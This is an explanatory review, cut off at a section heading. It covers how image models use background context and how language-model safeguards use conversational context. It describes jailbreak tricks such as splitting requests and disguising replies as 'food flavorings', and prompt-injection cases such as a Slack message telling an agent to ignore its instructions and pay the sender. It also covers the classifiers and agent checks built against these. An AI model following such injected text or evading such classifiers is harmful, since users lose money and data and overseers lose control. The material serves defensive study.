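Training reduces a model's errors on the training data, regardless of why a cue works. In an invented example, half the training pictures show cows and half show camels. The animal's shape gives the right answer in 90% of pictures and the ground it stands on in 95%, and the two cues err independently. When the cues disagree, the ground is right more often (0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all pictures) than the shape (0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%). The model therefore does best by following the ground whenever they disagree. This makes it 95% accurate, compared with 90% using shape alone, so training pushes the model to rely on the ground.

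Now suppose the model is used in a region where each animal stands on grass half the time. Its accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that used only shape would still reach 90%. Relying on the ground raised accuracy by 5 points in the first region and lowered it by 40 in the second, but a test set drawn from the original photographs would show only the gain.

Such cues are hard to find in advance. Groh notes that methods for explaining a model's predictions often miss shortcuts that nobody already suspects, but that people can guess many shortcuts. In medical diagnosis, for example, surgical markings are worth testing for.

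### Animals at new camera sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured the effect of a new setting using camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The study used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten sites was tested on pictures from those sites on other days and from nine new sites. The sites were all in one region and had much the same species, so the main change was the location.

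| What the classifier used | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, most confident frame of a sequence | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Cropped animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped animal, most confident frame of a sequence | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved the error at both familiar and new sites. But the classifier still made 2.4 times as many errors at new sites, so the background can't be the whole problem. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites, and a crop still includes some vegetation. People drew the crop boxes, so a working system would also have to find the animals itself.

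The cameras took up to five frames per trigger, about a second apart. These frames are also context, and they helped more at new sites than at familiar ones, most clearly in locating animals. On single frames, one detector scored 77.1 out of 100 at the training sites and 70.2 at the new ones. With the most confident frame of each sequence, it scored 84.8 and 84.1. Another frame may show the same animal more clearly, and this benefit does not depend on what the site looks like.

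Adding more pictures from the same sites helped little. In a supplementary test, using all the cropped training pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites from 80.6% to 83.4%.

*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. It attributes failures in new regions to unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds, and cropping can't help a classifier name a species it has never seen. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife model on the 2018 pictures and on pictures from the African savanna.

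### Swapped backgrounds

Because camera sites differ in many ways at once, they cannot show how much the background matters by itself. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated it by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, including dogs, insects and vehicles. In one test set, each object's new background came from a picture of the same class. In another, it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a model relies on the background:

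background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

A standard network trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6 points. Across the ten models tested, the gap ranged from 6 to 22 points and tended to be smaller for more accurate models. Models trained on backgrounds alone correctly classified 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for random guessing.

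An attacker could exploit this without adding any noise. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one real background that made a model report the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because the attacker chooses the most effective background for each object. The single most effective insect background made the model report an insect for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

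In ordinary photographs, however, the background helped far more often than it hurt. One model classified about 35% of the pictures correctly only with the help of the background, and misclassified about 3% because of it. The 35% is probably too high, because Xiao and colleagues estimated it using pasted objects, and pasting itself lowers accuracy. The model's accuracy was 86.0% on unaltered pictures but 73.8% on objects pasted onto backgrounds of the right class.

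To remove the shortcut, they trained a model on pictures of objects with random backgrounds, which carry no information about the label. The table compares this model with two models trained on ordinary pictures.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Random backgrounds in training | Ordinary training, four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 86.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 73.8% | 71.3% | 89.9% |
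| Random backgrounds | 53.6% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Backgrounds always from one particular wrong class | 48.8% | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Training on random backgrounds made the model almost insensitive to the background. Its accuracy fell by 12.7 points on untouched pictures and rose by 18.0 on those with random backgrounds. By these figures, the training raises overall accuracy only if more than about 41% of the pictures the model is used on have uninformative backgrounds. If the comparison uses the same-class set instead of the untouched pictures, the loss shrinks to 2.5 points and the break-even share to 12%. The true share is probably between the two, because training on pasted objects also taught the model to handle the traces of pasting.

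The last column complicates the case against context. A model trained on four times as many ordinary pictures did better in every row, though its background gap was still 14.3 points. Extra data helped much more here than it did with the camera traps, perhaps because ImageNet's photographs come from many places instead of ten fixed sites. Training on the larger collection with random backgrounds might have worked better still, but Xiao and colleagues don't report testing this.

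### An elephant in the living room

Context can also affect how a detector labels the other objects in a scene. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in another. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

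To measure how often a pasted object changed the detection of other objects, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. They counted a position as affected if the boxes for the original objects had an average overlap of less than 0.5 with the boxes from the unedited picture. They found that 20.6% of positions were affected. When the pasted object covered none of the original objects, the figure fell to 4.5%. Most of the changes therefore came from hiding part of an original object, which would make recognition harder for any detector.

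Even the 4.5% may not all come from context. Detectors usually delete boxes that overlap a box with a higher confidence score. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that when one box is deleted, the detector may keep a second box that it would have deleted, and then delete a third that overlaps the second. Pasting also leaves sharp edges that real photographs lack.

In one of their experiments, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but became correct when they also blanked out the parts of the box that were not cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog". The cat's pixels were the same throughout, so the detector must have been using information from around the cat.

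### Do newer models have the same weakness?

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including the vision-language model CLIP, on objects pasted into increasingly unsuitable scenes. They chose the scenes using the models' own notion of similarity. The final layer of an ImageNet classifier has a list of weights, u, for each class, and the distance between classes i and j is

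D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The distance between two classes is small if the classifier uses similar features to recognise them. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They then removed the original object from each of 1,137 photographs and inserted objects from classes at different distances from the original class. For example, they might replace a bird on a branch with another bird or with a television.

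Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest objects to the most distant. CLIP followed the same pattern, so learning from text as well as images did not remove the dependence on context. For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance instead. These were more often human settings than natural ones, and Bersch and colleagues can't yet explain why.

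The decline depends on the distance measure. The researchers got quite different curves when they used distances from a dictionary of word meanings or from CLIP's text descriptions. The result therefore concerns visual similarity as classifiers learn it. The researchers did not check whether people would find the same combinations strange.

They also looked inside several Vision Transformers, networks that divide a picture into small squares and combine the information from them. In some errors, many squares pointed to the correct object, but the model gave too much weight to something else and its final answer was wrong. For the main model, the correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that used the squares to choose between the top two answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures.

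A newer vision-language model shows a similar effect on real photographs. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) reports that SigLIP2 identified 92.0% of animals on common backgrounds and 82.4% on rare ones. The test set defines rare backgrounds partly by CLIP's poor results on them, so the gap may overstate the effect of a typical unusual background. The ORIC test found a similar weakness in GPT-5.

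### A patch in the corner

*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can alter part of an object's surroundings but not the object itself, the reverse of the stop sign example. The researchers placed a patch in the top-left corner of a picture, away from every object of the type they wanted to hide, and the detector stopped finding many of those objects.

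The attack works because any part of the picture can influence a detection in the YOLOv2 detector, since the receptive field of each output can cover the whole picture. This lets the detector use a road as evidence for a car, but it also lets the patch affect the car's detection from elsewhere in the picture.

Saha and colleagues designed one patch for each of the 20 categories in PASCAL VOC, using half of the pictures for design and half for testing. Each patch covered less than 6% of the picture. Mean average precision fell from 76.9 to 56.2 out of 100. The effect varied widely by category, with the score for trains falling from 87.6 to 42.1 and the score for dining tables hardly changing.

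They also ruled out some simpler explanations. A white square, random noise and an ordinary pasted object all left the score within half a point of its normal value, so covering the corner did little harm unless the attacker had tuned the pattern. The attack also worked on the KITTI driving images, where the score for cars fell from 59.0 to 31.8. But the attacker had white-box access and inserted the patch digitally, so these tests do not show how well a printed patch on a wall or billboard would work.

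Two obvious defences failed once the attacker knew about them. A separate network identified patched pictures with 98.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 5.5% when the attacker tuned the patch to fool it too. Blurring the picture raised the detector's score under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but a patch designed with the blur in mind lowered the score to 53.3.

### Limiting how far the detector can look

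Saha and colleagues then tried to reduce the detector's use of context. Their main method measures how strongly each part of the picture influences a detection, and penalises influence from outside the object's box. Let y be the detector's confidence in an object and A one layer's internal values, with k indexing the features at each position (i, j). The influence of a position is

βᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aᵢⱼₖ|

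The derivative measures how much the confidence changes when an internal value changes slightly. The researchers divide each βᵢⱼ by the total of all of them, so that the results add up to 1, and train the detector to increase the share inside the box. If a car's own box accounts for 0.7 of the influence, the other 0.3 comes from its surroundings, and the training is meant to reduce that 0.3.

They compared this penalty with two cruder ways to limit the use of context. One trained the detector on pictures with out-of-place objects pasted in, which made context a less reliable cue. The other shrank the receptive field by preventing the network's later layers from combining information from neighbouring positions. They designed new patches for each version of the detector.

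| Detector | Score on clean pictures | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Trained with pasted objects | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Smaller receptive field | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The penalty recovered about two-fifths of the performance lost to the attack and lowered the score on clean pictures by less than one point. It may not have recovered more because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a patch's pixels can change by any amount. A detector can therefore ignore slight changes in the corner and still react to a large one.

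Shrinking the receptive field stopped the attack completely but made the detector much worse at detecting objects. Even under attack, the detector with the smaller field scored lower than the one with the penalty. Saha and colleagues also point out that applying the same limit to every object harms the detection of large ones. Detecting a bus that fills half the picture requires a larger view than detecting a distant pedestrian.

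Certified patch defences use small receptive fields to obtain a guarantee. They prove that no patch up to a chosen size can change the answer for a particular picture. The simplest version lets many features, each of which sees only a small square, vote on the label. If the patch is p pixels wide, each feature sees a square r pixels wide, and neighbouring squares start s pixels apart, then the patch can affect at most

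k = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a picture 224 pixels wide with r = 17 and s = 8, which gives a grid of 26 by 26 features, or 676 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 6 features in each direction, or 36 votes. At worst, it moves all 36 from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 72. If "stop" wins by 400 votes to 250, no patch of that size can overturn the result, wherever it is and whatever it shows. If "stop" wins by 340 to 310, the defence can't promise anything.

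With r = 150, a patch in the middle of the picture would affect every feature, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof therefore depends on small views, which also make each vote less reliable because a 17-pixel square may contain only part of one letter on the sign. YOLOv2 lost 17 points on clean pictures, which gives a rough idea of how much a strict limit can reduce performance. However, that detector had no certificate, and its resistance was shown only in experiments with one patch size in one corner.

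### Judging the object and the picture separately

Janouskova and colleagues argue against treating every link between an object and its background as harmful. A blurred animal next to its owners is probably a dog, and a model that ignores the owners loses evidence. Their method, RCOR, makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the whole picture, then chooses between them.

A general detector first draws boxes around possible objects without naming them. It gives each box a weight w, which is high if the box seems to contain a complete, prominent object. A classifier then labels each cropped box, and RCOR selects the crop with the highest product of w and the classifier's confidence p. The label from this crop, k, becomes the final answer if

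wₖ pₖ > w₁ p_F

Otherwise, RCOR uses the label from the whole picture. Here p_F is the confidence of the whole-picture prediction, and w₁ is the highest weight of any box. If there is only one box, the weights cancel and RCOR uses the more confident prediction. For a clearly visible cow on a beach, the crop prediction might be "cow" with 90% confidence and the whole-picture prediction "camel" with 60%, so RCOR would answer "cow". If fog hid most of the cow, the crop's confidence might fall to 30%, and RCOR would use the whole-picture label.

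The table below shows results for RCOR with the ordinary classifier ConvNeXt and with SigLIP2, neither of which needed further training. Each cell gives accuracy for the whole picture, the object alone and RCOR's choice between them.

| Test set | ConvNeXt | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary pictures | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4% | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3 / 89.2 / 90.0% | 92.0 / 91.0 / 92.6% |
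| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 / 77.6 / 77.7% | 82.4 / 83.0 / 84.3% |
| ObjectNet, household objects in odd places and positions | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9% | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0% |
| Hard ImageNet, objects closely tied to their backgrounds | 81.3 / 76.4 / 81.3% | 74.4 / 57.3 / 73.1% |

RCOR matched or beat the whole-picture model everywhere except with SigLIP2 on Hard ImageNet, where the detector often boxed the wrong thing. When the researchers used the correct label to find the object, RCOR beat the whole-picture model on that set too.

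Some of the benefit has little to do with context. Cropping enlarges the object, which makes its details easier to distinguish. Trimming the edges of every picture raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 76.7% on rare backgrounds and 37.5% on ObjectNet, close to RCOR's results. Such classifiers are normally tested with trimmed pictures, but Janouskova and colleagues had turned trimming off for their whole-picture baseline. Trimming helped much less on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, where it raised accuracy from 10.4% to 13.8%, compared with 25.6% for RCOR.

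RCOR also did not close the gap between common and rare backgrounds. For ConvNeXt, the gap fell from 15.6 points to 12.3, and using the object alone left a gap of 11.5. Similarly, cropping the camera-trap images reduced errors everywhere but left a large difference between sites.

RCOR can still choose the wrong prediction when the background is strongly misleading. In Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures, each breed has its own background during training and a different one in the test. ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole pictures and, after further training on cropped dogs, 94.3% on the crops alone. RCOR reached only 83.0% because the whole-picture model was sometimes wrong but more confident than the crop model.

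Many species of fungi grow only in certain conditions, so the ground around a mushroom helps to identify it. Using the crop alone lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, even after training on crops, while RCOR raised it slightly to 48.2%.

### Removing, limiting or separating context

The next table shows, in points, how each remedy changed the results of the model it started from. The studies used different scores and tests, so the figures indicate the kind of trade-off each remedy makes, not how the remedies rank.

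| Remedy | Change on ordinary pictures | Change under shift or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removing: random backgrounds in training | −12.7 | +18.0 with random backgrounds |
| Removing: object alone, ConvNeXt / SigLIP2 | −0.1 / −5.0 | +6.0 / +0.6 on rare backgrounds |
| Limiting: penalty on outside influence | −0.8 | +8.6 under patch attack |
| Limiting: smaller receptive field | −17.3 | +3.3 under patch attack |
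| Separating: RCOR, ConvNeXt / SigLIP2 | +1.0 / +0.3 | +6.1 / +1.9 on rare backgrounds |

Separating the two predictions has the best record on natural changes of setting, since it was the only remedy that did not lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. But Janouskova and colleagues did not test it against an attacker, and its rule for choosing between the predictions looks easy to exploit. A patch in the corner of the picture doesn't change the crop of a stop sign, so the model that sees only the crop might still be 90% confident of "stop". If the patch makes the whole-picture model 95% confident of "speed limit", RCOR will choose the wrong label. The attacker might also make the detector pick out the patch instead of the sign. A system could instead raise an alarm whenever the two predictions disagree, though it would also flag harmless pictures such as the cow in the fog.

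The penalty has the better evidence of working against patches, but only on one detector from the 2010s, which still lost 11 points under attack. Where an attack could be disastrous, a certified defence may justify its lower accuracy, because average scores don't reflect an attacker's ability to choose when to strike.

Without an attacker, whether to keep the background depends on whether its link to the object holds in new environments. A designer can test this by holding back several sites from training and comparing accuracy on whole pictures with accuracy on crops at each one. If whole pictures give higher accuracy at every new site, as they might for fungi that need a particular soil, the background is worth keeping. If they do so only at the training sites, the model has probably learned to recognise the sites instead of the objects.

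## How do language models use context to recognise hostile inputs?

A patch in the corner of a picture could hide a train from YOLOv2 because every part of the picture could influence each detection. A language model's context is all the text it has received so far, and by design, every earlier word can similarly affect the next word the model produces.

In a chat, that text includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies. An agent, which is a language model that can also act by calling tools such as an email program, adds whatever the tools return. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe the context of an agent at step t as, in slightly simplified notation,

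Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here s is the operator's instructions, u is the user's task, each a is an earlier action by the agent, and each o is the text returned by an action, such as an email or a web page. He and colleagues treat s and u as trustworthy and assume that an attacker can write into o. The model processes all four as one stretch of text.

The rest of a conversation can make a message more or less suspicious. Suppose someone asks, "Which evenings is the flat empty?" This is an ordinary question to a letting agent, but it suggests a burglary if the same person has just asked how to open the lock without a key. "How do I kill the children before the parent?" sounds alarming alone but is routine in a conversation about software, because programmers call a running program a parent process and the programs it starts child processes. A filter that checks each message separately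 will tend to pass the first question and block the second.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide information its safeguards are meant to withhold. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tries to stop jailbreaks with classifiers, additional models that look for dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

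In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in checking prompts and replies separately. Some attackers split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless inside a longer text. Others got the model to disguise its reply, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A reply about mixing food flavourings looks innocent unless the classifier also sees the prompt, which shows what the term stands for.

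Both tricks tend to make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then repeatedly checks the growing reply together with the prompt. They used an existing prompt classifier for this, without any special training. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers, so they built a two-stage system. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because that classifier doesn't refuse anything itself.

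The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the values Claude computes anyway while it writes. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the probe calculates

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of Claude's internal values at that point, and W and b are numbers learned in training. A high z indicates harmful content. The internal values already depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so the probe gets its context almost for free.

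Training the probe raises a problem, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two conversations can open with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens, which gives z̄, and then weight each position's contribution to the training error by

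wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

A position with an average score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. The probe is therefore penalised very little for scoring the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless one.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger exchange classifier also runs, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This kind of combination did better than either part alone on a fixed collection of past jailbreaks. The probe's errors and the classifier's errors were also more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers.

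### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic offered bounties to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In the next table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, as scored by other language models.

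| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

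The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because red-teamers found so few jailbreaks. At the older pair's rate, they would find about four in 226,000 queries on average, and would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. For the final system, the corresponding chance of finding at most one is about 12%.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of context. The model that checked replies in the older pair was smaller than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the two-stage test used different questions and bounties.

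Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system. A universal jailbreak here means one that gets the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak within the programme is therefore only limited evidence that a system can withstand a determined expert.

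The final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% refused by the rebuilt older pair in the table. The rate counts every refused query, including any that were rightly refused. Refusals of harmless queries may also be more common on some topics than others, since the probe on its own flagged more of the benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

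More context doesn't always reveal whether an input is hostile. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner may have exactly the same conversation with a model, and a classifier that sees only the text must treat them alike.

### Does the action serve the user's task?

Jailbreaks come from the user, but in a prompt injection attack the user is honest and the hostile instructions are in outside text that an agent reads while doing its job. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer unread messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. One message tells the agent to ignore its instructions and make a bank payment to the sender.

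A bank payment is wrong if the user didn't ask for it, even though payments are not harmful in themselves and people do ask agents to make them. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore propose testing whether each instruction serves the user's task, instead of whether it is harmful.

Their system, Task Shield, uses a language model to extract the instructions from every message, including the agent's own plans and the text its tools return. The model then gives each instruction e a score c between 0 and 1 for its contribution to each of the user's tasks, u₁ to uₙ, and adds the scores:

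C(e) = c(e, u₁) + … + c(e, uₙ)

Task Shield scores an agent's actions by how much they contribute to what the user asked for. If the user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores highly, even though it doesn't book one. If the user wants an email sent to Alice, an email to Bob contributes nothing. When an action's total score is zero, Task Shield blocks it or warns the agent, and reminds the agent of what the user wanted.

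Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. The benchmark has 97 harmless tasks and, in the version that *ActGuard* (2026) describes, 629 attack cases. The table shows results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, against the most effective of three standard injections.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
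|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 67.3% | 84.5% |
| Classifier that looks for injections | 8.0% | 21.1% | 41.2% |
| Task Shield | 2.1% | 69.8% | 73.2% |

The injection classifier stopped most attacks but also kept the agent from doing much of its work. Task Shield stopped more attacks and slightly increased the share of tasks completed. Repeating the user's request is a much simpler use of context. It gave the best results when there was no attack, but let more than a quarter of the attacks succeed. Each task ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

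Meta's LlamaFirewall combines two kinds of check. PromptGuard 2 scans text for known jailbreak techniques without using the user's goal, while AlignmentCheck compares the agent's whole sequence of actions with that goal. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues explain in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that the first PromptGuard also tried to detect attempts to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. They therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to jailbreaks and used AlignmentCheck to detect redirection.

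They tested both parts on recorded AgentDojo runs by ten models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The test counted a completed harmless task as a failure if the check flagged it. The drop from 47.7% to 43.1% therefore means that AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about 10% of the successful harmless runs, compared with 1.5% for PromptGuard 2. On Meta's own benchmark, AlignmentCheck detected more than 80% of the attacks, with a false positive rate below 4%. An operator could reasonably expect AlignmentCheck's false positive rate to fall between its rates on the two tests, depending on the tasks.

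These were replays, so the agents could not recover from a false alarm the way they can with Task Shield. The recordings also covered only one style of injection. AlignmentCheck was much slower than PromptGuard 2.

Measuring attack success rates accurately also requires careful scoring. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scorer that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even for a legitimate purpose. For example, if an attacker tried to make the agent send money, a scorer like this would count the user's own rent payment as a successful attack. The scorer in the paper gave a success rate of 21.7% for runs in which the true rate was 1.2%.

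### Training the agent to make the comparison

He et al. argue that many defences fail because they test whether outside text resembles known injections. The attacker can reword that text, but not the user's request. In their tests of existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average. When attackers could watch the results and revise their text, the figure was 41.8%.

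Their own defence, RETA, trains the agent to reason before each step about whether its planned tool calls follow from the user's task. In a preliminary experiment to measure how much this reasoning adds, He and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B on examples of attacks and another on examples that also included the reasoning.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unfamiliar fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
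|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained on attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained on attacks, with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

Comparing actions with the task helped on every measure, but adaptive attacks still worked in 11 of 40 cases (27.5%), which is a small sample. The full version of RETA also trains on a varied set of attacks and rewards the agent only when it both resists the injection and finishes the job. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another, and no single kind reached 10%. Both models were small, and RETA's designers chose the attacks.

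### When outside text is supposed to give instructions

Some users want an agent to follow instructions from outside their prompt. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the list contains an electricity bill and some groceries. Paying the bill serves the user's task only because the list mentions it. If somebody else adds a false bill to the list, paying that one seems to serve the task equally well.

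*AutoDojo* (2026) found that in banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The same general pattern held for agents with prompt-based defences and filters. A precise request gives a check more to compare an action against and leaves the agent less reason to look for instructions elsewhere.

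Another approach tests whether outside text caused an agent's action. *MELON* (2025) uses the observation that an agent under a successful attack depends less on the user's task and more on the injected one. It runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked and compares the tool calls. If the agent still tries to make a bank payment, for example, the outside text probably caused it. *AttriGuard* (2026) also looks for tool calls caused by outside text, and reports that agents complete nearly as many tasks as they do without a defence, with occasional false positives.

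The to-do list is difficult for this approach too, because the list really does cause the legitimate payment. AgentDojo contains few such cases, so its results may overstate how well defences work if they distrust all outside instructions. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes legitimate third-party instructions to test this. *ActGuard* uses both benchmarks.

Filters that ignore the user's task can interfere with ordinary work. In *AutoDojo*, fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent and much stronger model, succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero but cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks tailored to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. For this model, the added protection does not seem to justify the drop in completed tasks.

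However, more capable models are not always more resistant to hostile inputs. In *AgentSentry* (2026), Qwen3-Max completed 85.6% of harmless tasks, more than the other agents tested, but one family of injections succeeded against it 60.7% of the time.

### Who can write into the context?

Anyone who can write into the context can influence both the model and any check that reads the same text. A single paragraph on a hostile web page might cause an agent to make a payment and cause the check to classify that payment as part of the user's task. SCEME had a similar weakness, since its context check used the same pixels that fooled the detector. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield is open to adaptive attacks because it relies on a language model to extract and score the instructions.

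Designers often put markers around outside text or tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* argues that such measures make attacks harder but don't fix the underlying problem, because the injected text still arrives through the same channel as everything else. A model that can learn from examples in its context can also learn from an attacker's examples. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024, was an early demonstration that longer contexts give attackers room for more of these examples.

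Limiting the check's input reduces this risk. In its AgentDojo test, AlignmentCheck searched only the agent's own messages for violations and left out the emails and web pages. But the agent writes its messages after reading those emails and pages (in the formula for Hₜ, each action a can depend on every earlier o), so an attacker can still influence the check indirectly.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action Google Chrome's agent proposes. The critic receives only a summary of the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, and does not report how many attacks it stops or how often it rejects a harmless action.

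The missing context could matter if, for example, a user asks for the cheapest blue T-shirt and text on a shopping page steers the agent to an expensive one. A summary such as "add blue T-shirt to basket" agrees with the request. To notice the problem, the critic would need to see the other prices, which are on the page that the attacker may have written. For such cases, Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task, and it is designed to pause before a purchase so that the user can approve or complete it.

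An operator can also block actions according to the damage they could do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a classifier now checks actions by default on most plans and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the assistant goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without a classifier check. This reduces the number of checks, but an injection can enter the context through a file the assistant reads.

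Fixed rules about which tool calls a task permits avoid persuasion because they do not interpret the attacker's text. The system in *Only What You've Signed up For* allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo, even adaptive ones, when the researchers supplied ideal rules for every task. In ordinary use, a person or program has to write those rules from the user's request. "Complete my to-do list tasks" does not specify which payments to allow, so the system would have to ask the user or read the list.

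## How should a context defence be tested, and what makes one hard to defeat?

SCEME caught about 80% of the ordinary miscategorising attacks that fooled the detector on PASCAL VOC, but less than 10% of those designed to evade SCEME as well. Testing with ordinary attacks alone would have hidden this weakness, because they evade SCEME only by chance.

### A short history of tests that were too easy

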